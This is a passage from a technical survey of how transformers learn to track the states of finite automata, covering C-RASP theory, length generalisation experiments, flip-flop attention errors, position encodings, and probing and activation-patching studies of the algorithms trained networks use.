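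The complexity score adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision and the size of the weights. It also penalizes attention scores that depend on position, which discourages accidental attention between positions too far apart to occur together in training. According to the theorem, once n exceeds some length N_0, the chosen network is right on all inputs up to length n, although the learner has checked it only up to n/2.

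The proof works by elimination. A C-RASP program translates into a network design that works at all lengths and has a bounded complexity score, so the learner never has to accept a score above that bound. Only finitely many different algorithms fall within the bound. Each wrong one fails on some string, and the learner rejects it once n/2 reaches that string's length. When n is large enough, only correct algorithms are left.

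It is harder to count the algorithms when networks learn their position vectors, because a network that accepts longer inputs has more parameters. Huang and colleagues therefore describe all these networks with one mathematical object, the limit transformer, which accepts inputs of any length. Its position vectors repeat with a fixed period. It can adjust attention scores based on the distance between two positions, but only up to a fixed distance. C-RASP's periodic and local operations express the same restrictions.

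The idealised learner sees every possible short input, fits all of them perfectly and then finds an almost minimal solution, but real training by gradient descent does none of this reliably. Huang and colleagues also give no practical bound on N_0, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether training on strings of length 50 is enough. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C*-RASP, a variant with a similar guarantee that also relies on an idealised learner.

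The guarantee is less informative about tasks without a C-RASP program. If no limit transformer can do a task, the complexity of the learner's networks must grow without bound. But Huang and colleagues leave open whether limit transformers can do some tasks that have no such program. Their main tool for ruling out limit transformers is a proof that the first half of a string of length 2N can influence the second half only through about log N bits. This bound rules out copying arbitrary strings, but it can't rule out any finite-state task, because an automaton's state summarizes the first half in a constant number of bits. The prediction that transformers will fail on the flip-flop therefore rests on experiments.

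Those experiments used 17 regular languages that Bhattamishra and colleagues assembled in 2020. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs with periodic and local operations for 13 of them and proved that the other four have none. They trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150, counting a string as correct only if the network was right at every step. The networks generalised on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. The researchers chose the network sizes and training settings using performance on strings of up to 100 symbols, so this was a weaker test of generalisation than training on 50 suggests. Even so, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive theory of length generalisation known.

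### A test for any automaton

With 17 languages, researchers could look for a program or an impossibility proof for each one. In August 2026 Yang, Veseli and colleagues published a method that decides whether any given regular language has a program in the basic version of C-RASP without position numbers.

C-RASP can be described in terms of cascades, the chains of components that the Krohn–Rhodes theorem uses (the algebraic name is iterated wreath products). Here each component is a counter that holds an integer and adds to it or subtracts from it at every step. The amount can depend only on the input symbol and on whether the totals of earlier counters are above or below certain thresholds. A language has a C-RASP program exactly when a cascade of such counters recognises it.

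Without the restriction to thresholds, two counters could recognise any language. One would track the position t, and the other would read its exact value and add 2^t whenever the input is 1. Together, the two totals would encode the entire string.

For regular languages, bounded counters are enough. These can be the automata for brackets nested up to some depth k. Yang, Veseli and colleagues define these bracket languages by starting with (ab)* for depth 1 and wrapping each language in another pair of brackets to get the next. The automaton for depth k keeps a count between 0 and k and enters a permanent error state if the count leaves this range. The regular languages in C-RASP are exactly those that cascades of these automata can recognise. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem instead builds automata from flip-flops and groups, but C-RASP can't express flip-flops or any group with more than one element.

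This class lies between the r-trivial and the aperiodic automata. Many languages can be ruled out by checking the transition monoid of their smallest automaton. A map in this monoid is idempotent if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. If a language has a C-RASP program, its smallest automaton is aperiodic and no two different idempotent maps can each be reached from the other by reading more input. The flip-flop fails this check because "set to 0" and "set to 1" are both idempotent and each can be reached from the other by reading one more symbol. The language (ab)* passes because the maps for ab and ba are both idempotent, but neither can be reached from the other.

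Passing this check doesn't guarantee that a program exists. The full method tries to build the cascade one counter at a time, working through the monoid in groups of mutually reachable maps. At each step, it looks for a counter that stays within bounds on the current group and separates maps that the existing counters don't. If some maps remain unseparated and no such counter exists, the language has no program. The running time is polynomial in the size of the monoid, which can be much larger than the number of states.

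### Two languages that look alike

Yang, Veseli and colleagues open their paper with the languages (ab+bbaa)* and (ab+aabb)*. Strings in the first are chains of the blocks ab and bbaa, and strings in the second are chains of ab and aabb. The first automaton has six states and the second has five, counting the error state in each. Both are aperiodic and neither is r-trivial, so the older classes don't distinguish between the two languages, but only (ab+bbaa)* has a C-RASP program.

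A program can begin with h, the number of a's minus the number of b's. For (ab+bbaa)*, this leaves one ambiguity. After b and after bba, h is −1 in both cases, although the next symbol must be b in one case and a in the other. A second total resolves it:

u = #[b and h = −1] − #[a and h = −1].

It rises to 1 when a bbaa block begins and returns to 0 at the block's third symbol. On the string bbaaab, the totals are:

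| Symbol | b | b | a | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the five legal situations now has a different pair (h, u), and any illegal symbol produces a pair that isn't among these five. As in the program for (ab)*, a final count checks that no illegal pair has occurred.

In (ab+aabb)*, h is 1 both after a and after aab, but the next symbol can be a or b after a and must be b after aab. Another total could separate these situations only if its value differed between them. It would also have to return to the same value at the end of each block, or it would drift out of range on long strings. But reading b completes the block from either situation, and it changes the total by the same amount because the symbol and h are the same. The total can therefore end at the same value only if it was already the same before the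 b, so it can't distinguish the two situations.

Adding more totals doesn't help, because this automaton contains a flip-flop. From either "after a" or "after aab", reading ba completes the current block and leads to "after a", while reading baab leads to "after aab", so the two strings act as "set to 0" and "set to 1". In (ab+bbaa)*, neither letter ever takes two different legal states to the same legal state, so no strings can act this way.

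### How well the predictions hold up

Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained small transformers on 125 regular languages, 100 of which they generated systematically. Each network saw up to 10,000 strings of at most 50 symbols and had to output the automaton's state after every symbol. The networks had no position vectors. The researchers also put a separator after each symbol and asked for the state only at the separators, so that a network couldn't read the answer off the current symbol.

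A comparison on the two similar languages, at lengths up to 150, matched the theory's prediction. In the main tests, which went up to length 500, networks stayed almost perfect on the languages in C-RASP but failed on the others soon after inputs exceeded the training length. Using ten times as many training strings did not change this pattern. It also held on 50 more languages with deeper nesting, for which the training strings had up to 200 symbols.

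The table compares the predictions of three classes with the results.

| Language | r-trivial? | In C-RASP? | Aperiodic? | Networks generalised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains an a | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (ab)* | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (ab+bbaa)* | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (ab+aabb)* | no | no | yes | no |
| flip-flop | no | no | yes | no |
| parity | no | no | no | no |

The r-trivial class is too small and the aperiodic class is too large. Circuit complexity doesn't help either, since every language in the table is in TC0 and all except parity are in AC0. However, the experiments can't show whether the full method predicts better than the simple check on idempotent maps, because very few of the test languages pass the check without having a program.

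The success on (ab)* seems to conflict with Li and Cotterell's experiments, in which networks with only global heads and no position vectors failed to generalise perfectly on this language. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that Li and Cotterell tested only three languages that are in C-RASP but not r-trivial. They also note that Li and Cotterell's networks were trained to classify whole strings as inside or outside the language, while their own received feedback after every symbol. The small number of languages can't explain different results on the same language, so the extra feedback seems the more likely reason.

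The way Yang, Veseli and colleagues selected networks probably contributed too. For each language, they chose the network size and learning rate that gave the best accuracy on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five networks that were perfect at the training lengths. Success therefore shows that some networks generalise, not that a typical one does. The failures are stronger evidence, because even this search found no network that generalised well on a language outside C-RASP.

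The 2026 method doesn't cover networks with position encodings. Yang, Veseli and colleagues expect that extending it to periodic and local operations will require new techniques.

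## What small transformers learn when trained on automata

Researchers were training transformers on automata before most of this theory existed. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained small transformers, with at most four layers, on strings of up to 50 symbols. The network had to predict which symbols could legally come next at every step, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. On (ab)*, the transformers got every string right, even those longer than any in training. On parity, they got 69% of strings right at the training lengths and none of the longer ones. On brackets nested up to two deep, they got 75% right at the training lengths and 3% on longer strings. An LSTM, a recurrent network with trained gates that control what its hidden vector keeps, made no errors on any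 of these languages.

Bhattamishra and colleagues suspected that transformers generalise on the simplest aperiodic languages but not on nested ones. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained in 2026 did generalise on nested brackets, so this part of the early result has not held up, although the finding that transformers fail on parity has.

### Nineteen automata at length 100

In 2022 Liu and colleagues trained transformers under more favorable conditions. Their networks used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a width of 512 and 1 to 16 layers. They trained the networks on freshly drawn random sequences of length 100 and gave the correct state at every position as feedback. The 19 tasks included modular counters, walks between walls, nested brackets and rearrangements of three, four and five objects. On every task, at least one network exceeded 99% accuracy on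 new sequences of the same kind.

That figure describes the best of 20 training runs. The table gives the best and the median run, in percent.

| Task | 2 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk between walls, nine places | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| parity | 99.8 / 83.0 | 99.7 / 84.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
| three cups | 27.2 / 26.8 | 100 / 99.6 | 100 / 99.3 |
| four cups | 17.6 / 15.1 | 72.5 / 43.6 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
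| five cups, even rearrangements only (A5) | 23.1 / 18.7 | 100 / 99.4 | 100 / 100 |
| five cups | 11.8 / 11.0 | 51.8 / 37.6 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

Training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy during training, including runs that eventually succeeded. Extra layers didn't always help. On a task with three independent parity bits, the best run reached 100% accuracy with 5 layers but only 80.6% with 16 layers, where the median run reached 48.4%. Averaging the weights over recent training steps generally made the results steadier. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

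The scores are also more lenient than those of Bhattamishra and colleagues, because they count single positions instead of whole strings. If errors fell independently, a network with 99% accuracy per position would get only 37% of 100-symbol sequences entirely right.

In training, solvable automata didn't always need fewer layers than non-solvable ones. The group A4, the even rearrangements of four objects, is solvable and is a subgroup of A5, which is not solvable. The best runs needed ten layers to reach 99% accuracy on A4 but only seven on A5. Liu and colleagues suggest that A5's labels, which have 60 possible values, may give the network more information than A4's, which have 12.

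The limits on fixed-depth transformers concern unbounded lengths, so the success on five cups doesn't contradict them. At length 100, the logarithmic construction needs only seven layers. But the networks that exceeded 99% on five cups had at least 13, and the best seven-layer run reached 32.8%.

These results are harder to reconcile with those of Merrill and Sabharwal, whose six-layer networks handled only about 23 positions of A5. The best six-layer network of Liu and colleagues averaged 98.8% accuracy over 100 positions. The likely reason is that Merrill and Sabharwal used all 60 elements of the group as input symbols, while Liu and colleagues used three. With three symbols, four consecutive inputs have 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations instead of about 13 million, so a layer can combine several inputs with a small lookup table.

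### Missing labels and unfamiliar inputs

Liu and colleagues then tested the transformers and LSTMs under harder conditions. In one set of experiments, the feedback revealed only part of the state, such as which cup was in the first position. On sequences of length 40, the best transformers still reached 99.6% to 100% accuracy, and the LSTMs 100%.

Leaving out labels did more damage. The researchers revealed the state at each position only with some probability. On the five-cup task with sequences of length 100, the transformers got worse as labels became rarer, while the LSTMs stayed accurate. On parity, both kinds of network coped with the missing labels.

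For parity, Liu and colleagues also changed the test inputs. The training strings had 40 symbols, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so about 96% of them contained between 14 and 26 ones. The test strings had the same length, but their share of ones ranged from 5% to 95%. The transformers did worse the further this share was from one half, while the LSTMs remained perfectly accurate.

This fits the researchers' suspicion that the networks count the 1s and look up the remainder. To check, they sorted test strings by the number of 1s and measured accuracy for each count. Accuracy fell as the count moved away from 20, as expected if the networks were counting. There would be little reason to expect accuracy to depend on the total count if the networks multiplied maps in pairs.

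However, the networks did worse on low counts than on high ones, which a lookup table alone doesn't explain. Low counts occur in training mostly near the beginning of a string, so a network may learn to connect them with early positions. Adding a random shift to the position numbers during training improved accuracy on low counts considerably, which supports this explanation. The evidence is still indirect, because the test measures only the networks' answers, and networks using other methods might also fail on unusual inputs.

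Accuracy also dropped sharply when transformers trained at length 40 were tested on longer strings, both on parity and on nested brackets, while LSTMs made no errors up to length 128. A transformer matched the LSTMs when it output each state before reading the next input and gave more weight to recent positions.

### Sporadic errors on a one-bit memory

The flip-flop requires no counting, so rare counts can't explain errors on it. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, the same five researchers trained transformers to recall a single stored bit. Each sequence had 512 symbols. Half were instructions, of which 10% were writes, 10% reads and 80% ignores. The standard network had six layers and 19 million parameters, although one attention head is enough to look up the latest write.

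These networks could appear perfect on new sequences drawn from the training distribution. The researchers also tested them on sparse sequences, with 98% ignore instructions, and dense ones, with 10%. Both kinds are possible under the training distribution but very rare. The chance that a stretch of 100 instructions contains no write is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰) in training, but more than 1 in 3 (0.99¹⁰⁰) in the sparse sequences.

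The transformers answered most of these reads correctly but made occasional errors on both kinds of sequence. Error rates varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, and even during a single run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

When transformers fail at this easy task on sparse sequences, one likely cause is that soft attention spreads over many positions. On dense sequences, the latest write is usually only two or so instructions back, so the difficulty may be in combining two requirements, since the head must find a position that is a write and is also later than all the other writes. In a simplified one-layer network whose position encodings grow linearly, a head can provably put nearly all its weight on the wrong position unless its weight matrices satisfy an exact orthogonality condition. There is no obvious reason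 why gradient descent would produce weights that meet this condition exactly.

They trained 10,625 transformers in search of a remedy, and including the rare cases in training worked best. When the training data mixed sparse, dense and more ordinary sequences, 6 of 25 runs made no detectable errors, and the rest made far fewer than before. More data of the original kind, longer training and larger networks also helped, but by orders of magnitude less.

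Several changes to training reduced the errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them. Hardly any setting reliably improved results on both sparse and dense sequences. Heavy dropout on the input vectors and a penalty on spread-out attention gave the best results on sparse sequences, while fixed position encodings worked better than trained ones on dense sequences. The penalty sharpened attention, but a sharp head can still concentrate on the wrong write, such as the first one in the sequence.

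Changing the attention mechanism has since worked better. *TRA* (2025) introduces threshold relative attention, a different way of combining a symbol's content with its position. It scored 100% on the flip-flop benchmark with every random seed, and its designers believe it is the first transformer to fully solve the benchmark. Two other modified forms of attention came very close in the same comparison. So the errors found in 2023 come from standard attention as trained and don't affect every attention-based network.

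### What position encodings help with

How a network receives position information affects which automata it learns and how well the solution generalizes to longer strings. The clearest case is (aa)*, where every symbol is the same, so only the length matters. Bhattamishra and colleagues studied it in networks without residual connections, so that the attention layers had to solve the task. When they supplied a position signal that alternates between +1 and −1, the networks made no errors, even on strings longer than those in training. The same signal did not help with (aaaa)*, which has a period of four.

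In another experiment, the network learned its own position vectors. For (aa)*, training produced almost the same alternating pattern, and the network made no errors at the training lengths. It got every longer string wrong because it had not learned vectors for the later positions.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with more ordinary encodings. On (abab)*, sine waves clearly outperformed a signal proportional to the position, probably because both the waves and the task repeat. At twice the training length, most of this advantage disappeared. On the nine-place walk, the two encodings did about equally well at length 40, but the sine waves did much worse at length 80.

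Networks make errors on longer strings partly because those strings have position numbers that weren't used in training. Shifting all positions by a random amount between 0 and 400 during training exposes the network to those numbers. This shift and removing the position encodings each substantially improved accuracy on longer strings for parity and brackets, but neither made the networks perfect.

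Removing position encodings can also create an obstacle. Bhattamishra and colleagues pointed out that in a run of identical symbols at the start of a string, every position then has the same vector, because an average of identical vectors is the same vector. The network can't tell one 1 from two, so even a very large network can't compute parity on every string. Liu and colleagues nevertheless got well above zero on parity without position encodings, even when scoring whole sequences, and attributed the difference to their larger networks. The two findings are compatible because the obstacle affects only strings that begin with at least two 1s, a quarter of random binary strings. A special start symbol removes the obstacle, because the symbol's share of the average shrinks with each further position and so indicates the position.

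Rotary encodings, common in current language models, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), a transformer with these encodings and a start symbol learned parity and counting modulo 6 up to the training length but no further. Two recurrent networks in the same comparison reached length 1,000 with every random seed. However, *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) concludes that recurrence helps only when the representation of the operations and the positional structure suit it.

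### How many examples training needs

Liu and colleagues gave each network between 600,000 and 5 million fresh sequences, depending on the task, and didn't try to find out how few would have been enough. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured that minimum in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. Their main task was addition modulo m, with m from 2 to 100 and maximum sequence lengths from 5 to 30. For each combination, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs classified all the held-out examples correctly. The test sequences had the same lengths as the training sequences, so the study did not test length generalisation. It took more than 200,000 training runs.

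A six-layer transformer needed about 2 million sequences to learn addition modulo 5 at a maximum length of 20 when it had to output the running total at each input. When it could write out the totals after reading the whole input, 1,700 sequences were enough. When it was trained on only the final sum, it learned only the smallest cases, while recurrent networks learned larger ones from orders of magnitude fewer examples.

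The transformer learned a single fixed length fairly efficiently, but it needed far more examples to learn a range of lengths. Training on one length helped little with another and sometimes worsened performance on it, which suggests that the network learned a separate solution for each length. Recurrent networks reused what they had learned across lengths, because they apply the same update at every step. Across the models in the study, those that shared more between lengths also generalised better to lengths outside the training range. Failure on longer inputs may therefore start within the training range, but a large enough training set hides it there.

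This could explain why the three-cup game looks easy in one study and hard in another. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on it to 100% accuracy, using fresh data throughout. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* reports a transformer that fitted its training sequences but failed on other sequences of the same task, and also suggests that more data is needed. Larger networks alone don't remove the difficulty. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, 275-million-parameter transformers did not completely learn general finite automata even at the training lengths.

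### Following gradient descent step by step

All these results come from training models and examining the outcome. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) instead proves what happens during training, for one simple language called "even pairs". This language contains the strings of a's and b's in which the pairs ab and ba together occur an even number of times. For example, aabba is in the language because it contains one of each. Each such pair marks a switch from one letter to the other, so their number is even exactly when the first and last symbols are the same, and the task requires no counting.

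Their network consists of one attention layer and a linear output layer, and all its weights start at zero. The loss is taken over all strings up to a maximum length. Training then has two phases:

1. Both layers grow quickly, until the attention layer's outputs for strings inside and outside the language can be separated by a flat boundary (a hyperplane).
2. The attention layer hardly changes any more. The linear layer keeps growing, at a logarithmic rate, and its direction approaches the boundary with the widest possible margin between the two groups. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps.

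The first phase is the difficult one to analyse, because both layers change at once and every symbol occurs in strings of both groups, so many of each symbol's effects on the weights cancel out. Huang, Liang and Yang handle parity only by having the network work in several passes and produce intermediate output.

The proof shows that gradient descent can find an attention pattern that solves a regular language, but it doesn't cover length generalisation. The network gives each combination of symbol and position an independent input direction, so training at one position doesn't determine the weights for a later one. The network also has no feedforward layer that could compose maps or look up remainders, so the proof doesn't explain how training found the solutions for three and five cups.

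### What a perfect score can hide

A successful run shows that training can find weights that work on nearly all inputs of the tested kind, but it can't prove that the network simulates the automaton exactly. Liu and colleagues evaluated each network on 2,048 sequences out of more than 10³⁰ possible. Suppose a parity network is right on strings with up to 79 ones and wrong on strings with 80 or more. Fewer than one in a billion random strings of length 100 contain 80 or more ones, so the network would almost certainly get a perfect score. Even 300,000 independent predictions without an error, roughly the number in the flip-flop tests, would establish with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 in 100,000.

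Accuracy is also weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses. Liu and colleagues therefore examined the attention weights of some networks, and for the nine-place walk the weights matched their two-layer construction well. In a four-layer network, heads in the first layer spread their attention evenly, as they would to compute running totals. Some heads in the last layer put most of their weight on the walker's latest contact with a wall and none on anything earlier. But the researchers could interpret only a few simple models, and they don't claim that the networks implement their constructions in general.

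Ordinary six-layer flip-flop networks had complicated attention patterns with no obvious counterpart to the one-head solution. After training with the penalty on spread-out attention, one head in a multi-layer network matched the ideal pattern exactly, attending to the latest write at each position, but networks trained this way still made errors.

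## Probing and intervening on networks that track state

An attention map shows which positions a head reads from, but not what information it copies or whether the network's answer depends on that information. Liu and colleagues write under their attention maps for the nine-place walk that the two-layer construction agrees with the solutions found in practice, but such maps can't establish this.

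Researchers can learn more from probing and activation patching. In probing, they train a small model, called a probe, to predict the state from the vectors that one layer produces for many inputs. The probe is usually linear, which makes it too weak to do the state tracking itself. If it predicts well on new inputs, the layer encodes the state in an easily readable form. The state may still be present in another form if the probe fails. For example, a vector might store the number of 1s in the input as a single number. This count determines the parity, but no linear probe can read the parity from it, because odd and even counts alternate along a line.

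Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on an original input and on a corrupted one that should lead to a different answer. They then run it on the corrupted input again, overwrite some of its vectors with those from the original run, and let the remaining layers continue. If the answer moves towards the original one, the overwritten vectors carried information that the answer depends on. Li and colleagues measure the effect as

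restoration = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_original − D_corrupted),

where D is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the corrupted answer. Suppose D is 8 in the original run, −8 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching. The restoration is then one half, and the network considers the two answers equally likely.

### Four algorithms and their signatures

Li and colleagues applied both methods to the cup game. They first predicted the results each of the four candidate algorithms would give on each test. For patching, they changed only the first rearrangement and then restored the vectors at all positions from the beginning up to some point.

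Consider the logarithmic construction on eight swaps. To reach the final answer, information about the first swap moves from position 1 to position 2 in the first layer, to position 4 in the second and to position 8 in the third. After the second layer, restoring the first three positions therefore has no effect on the final answer, and restoring the first four corrects it completely. Other algorithms move the information differently:

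| Algorithm | Positions to restore after layer l | Inputs after which a probe can read the state | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| sequential | the first l | the first l | follows the state probe or stays at chance |
| parallel | all, after a fixed number of layers | all, after a fixed number of layers | perfect after a fixed number of layers |
| associative | about the first 2^l | about the first 2^l | follows the state probe or stays at chance |
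| parity-associative | all for the parity, after a few layers; about the first 2^l for the rest | about the first 2^l | perfect after a few layers |

Three of these candidates come from earlier work. The associative algorithm is the logarithmic construction, and the parallel algorithm corresponds to the constant-depth solution for three cups. Li and colleagues added the parity-associative algorithm to describe how a simple heuristic can combine with a systematic method. They know of no earlier proposal for it.

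The parity-associative algorithm produces a distinctive patching pattern. If the original and corrupted answers have the same parity, patching gives the associative pattern. If their parities differ, the last position already holds the wrong parity after a few layers, so restoring earlier positions can't fully correct the answer. Averaged over both cases, patching in a region of the middle layers restores only about half of the original answer.

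### Two kinds of network

The main experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on the Pile, a large collection of text. Li and colleagues generated a million different sequences of 100 rearrangements of three objects, and another million for five objects. Each step could be any rearrangement, not only a swap. They fine-tuned the model on 90% of the sequences to predict the arrangement after every step, and kept the rest for analysis.

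All the networks analysed matched either the associative or the parity-associative signature, on both three and five objects. Training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce networks of different types. The probing and patching tests agreed, so a network with the associative signature under probing always had it under patching.

They found no sign of the sequential algorithm, which is not surprising because a 12-layer network that applied one rearrangement per layer could handle only 12 inputs. It is more informative that they also found no sign of the parallel algorithm on three cups. Even the networks that computed parity in parallel worked out the rest of the arrangement by combining longer and longer stretches of input.

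Separating the patching results by parity showed that the parity-associative networks compute parity at around layers 3 to 5. Restoring the earlier positions after those layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted. A linear probe could read the parity from the early layers of these networks, but in the associative networks it could do so only in the final layer or not at all.

In parity-associative networks trained on three cups, the vectors for the six arrangements formed a triangular prism near the last layer. One direction separated even from odd arrangements, and the other two separated three pairs, each made up of one even and one odd arrangement. The pairs varied between runs. One possible set is 123 with 213, 312 with 132, and 231 with 321, where swapping the first two digits turns each arrangement into its partner. The structure found for five cups was less complete.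 In three dimensions, the vectors formed four clusters according to where the first object ended up, and two of its five possible places shared a cluster.

Attention patterns gave further evidence. The parity-associative networks contained heads in their early layers that attended mainly to odd rearrangements, as expected if those heads were counting them. In one three-cup network, the best such head gave odd rearrangements significantly more attention than even ones at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested. No head in the associative networks did so at more than 6% of lengths. The strongest attention links in those networks formed a tree in which later layers connected positions further apart, as the logarithmic construction requires. The tree also had redundant and crossing links, perhaps because trees for several positions overlapped.

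Li and colleagues stress that showing an algorithm's signature is necessary for implementing it, but not sufficient. A network that implements the associative algorithm must show the pattern in the table, but a network that gathers information over spans of doubling length by another method could show it too. The evidence is particularly incomplete for the parity-associative type. The tests show that these networks combine the non-parity information hierarchically, but not what rule they use. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is brittle and may rely on heuristics or memorisation.

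### Which algorithm a network learns

The two types handled longer inputs differently. Li and colleagues measured the length at which accuracy first fell below 98%. Most networks were nearly perfect up to about their training length, and then accuracy dropped steeply. In the associative networks, accuracy on the parity and on the full arrangement fell at the same length. In the parity-associative networks, the parity stayed accurate on longer inputs than the arrangement did. The associative networks also generally stayed accurate on longer inputs than the parity-associative ones.

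The two types of network differ from early in training. Associative networks improve on parity and arrangement together, whereas parity-associative networks first learn the parity for the whole 100-input sequence and then the arrangements. Associative networks also tend to converge faster and to a lower loss. These patterns are distinct enough that Li and colleagues could classify networks after 10,000 training steps for their remaining experiments.

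To see what determines which type a model becomes, they compared Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes, with and without pretraining, and with up to 12 orderings of the data. Size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two types, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models usually became associative if pretrained on text and parity-associative if trained from scratch. The two architectures differ in several ways, including their position encodings and whether attention and feedforward layers run in parallel, and the experiments don't show which difference matters.

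Training on another task first could change the outcome:

- Parity: Networks that first learned to predict only the parity became parity-associative. This worked even on pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to be associative.
- Topics: Li and colleagues generated documents whose "words" were the six rearrangements of three objects, drawn from a mixture of four topics that favoured different rearrangements. Networks that first learned to predict the next word in these documents always became associative. A second set of topics had the same effect.
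- Random words: Predicting rearrangements drawn uniformly at random left the proportions unchanged.

The random-word control suggests that the statistical structure of the documents matters, not just exposure to the symbols. It's less clear why topics should favour the associative algorithm, since predicting words from topics doesn't require composing rearrangements.

Training on short sequences first didn't favour either type. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 inputs of each sequence, then on the first 25, 50 and finally 100. Two became associative and three parity-associative. After training on the first 25 inputs, all five were perfect at that length. They diverged only when the length rose to 50, where the associative models generalised and the others didn't.

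### Networks that track part of the state

A parity-associative network passes through a stage in which it tracks the parity of a long sequence but not the arrangement. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found that some transformers never get past tracking part of the state, and that this part isn't always the parity.

They trained small transformers on sequences of 100 elements drawn uniformly from various groups. Most of these networks had four layers, enough for 16 inputs if each layer doubles the span. The networks were accurate at the start of a sequence, but accuracy then fell to a level that depended on the group. With four cups, for example, knowing the parity narrows the 24 possible arrangements to 12, and the networks chose the right one about one time in 12, the same rate as guessing among those 12. One network trained for five million updates was still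 reliable only up to position 9, even by a lenient 75% threshold.

Parity can't help a network track the even rearrangements of four objects, the group A4, because it never changes. The group's 12 elements instead fall into three classes of four. At positions 17 to 100, a trained network identified the correct class 99.96% of the time but the correct element only 24.98% of the time, about what guessing within the class would give. Its predicted probabilities within the class were nearly uniform. Linear probes could also read the class from the network's vectors, but they performed close to chance at identifying the element within it.

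A product's class (called a coset in algebra) is exactly what can be determined about the product without knowing the order of its factors. Counting the odd rearrangements gives the parity, and adding numbers modulo 3 gives the class in A4. Zhang and Li proved that, for random inputs from the whole of a finite group, the best possible accuracy without order information approaches 1/f as the sequence gets longer, where f is the number of elements in a class. Consistent with this, shuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed the predictions beyond the exact beginning. A5 has only one class, containing all 60 elements, so a network that ignores order can only guess on long sequences. The transformers' accuracy on A5 was about one in 60.

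Some networks tracked more than these counts. One transformer trained on four cups sorted the 24 arrangements into six classes of four, which requires knowing the order of the inputs. It identified the class almost perfectly up to position 20, but its accuracy fell to 72% at position 100.

Zhang and Li also intervened on recurrent networks trained on A5. In one network, the hidden vector's components along three directions divided the 60 elements into 20 groups of three, and the groups' average vectors lay roughly at the corners of a dodecahedron. They ran the network on two sequences, swapped these components between the runs, and then fed both runs the same further inputs. Each run continued with the other's group, and its later predictions changed accordingly. This is strong evidence that the network uses these directions as memory, because it kept updating the swapped information correctly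 as it read later inputs.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In all these tasks, the inputs determine the state exactly. A hidden Markov model also has finitely many states, but at each step it moves randomly to a next state and emits a symbol. The symbols usually don't reveal the state, so an observer can at best assign a probability to each state. This list of probabilities is the belief state.

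Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Its three hidden states correspond to which of these comes next. At first the reader doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence begins:

| Symbols seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
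|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

To calculate the beliefs, let T^(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and moving to state j from state i. Writing the current belief as a row vector η, the belief after seeing x is

η' = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**),

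where **1** is a column of ones and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this example, the reader is certain of the state after at most three symbols. From then on, the belief puts probability 1 on a single state, and updating it is ordinary state tracking.

For other processes, the uncertainty never goes away. Mess3, one of the test processes, has three hidden states but infinitely many possible beliefs, which form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. Tracking these beliefs exactly is therefore not a finite-state task. The logarithmic method for weighted automata still applies, because a belief can be computed by multiplying matrices and then dividing once.

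Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3, then used linear regression to estimate the belief from the transformer's 64-dimensional vectors in the last layer. The estimates reproduced the fractal, which became sharper during training. The regression worked almost as well when fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle.

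However, on Mess3 the beliefs are closely tied to the next-symbol probabilities, which the network needs to output anyway. The second test process, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. It has only 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction, as three of the four rows do in the table above. A network still has to distinguish them because they lead to different predictions later. No single layer of the trained transformer represented the beliefs well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

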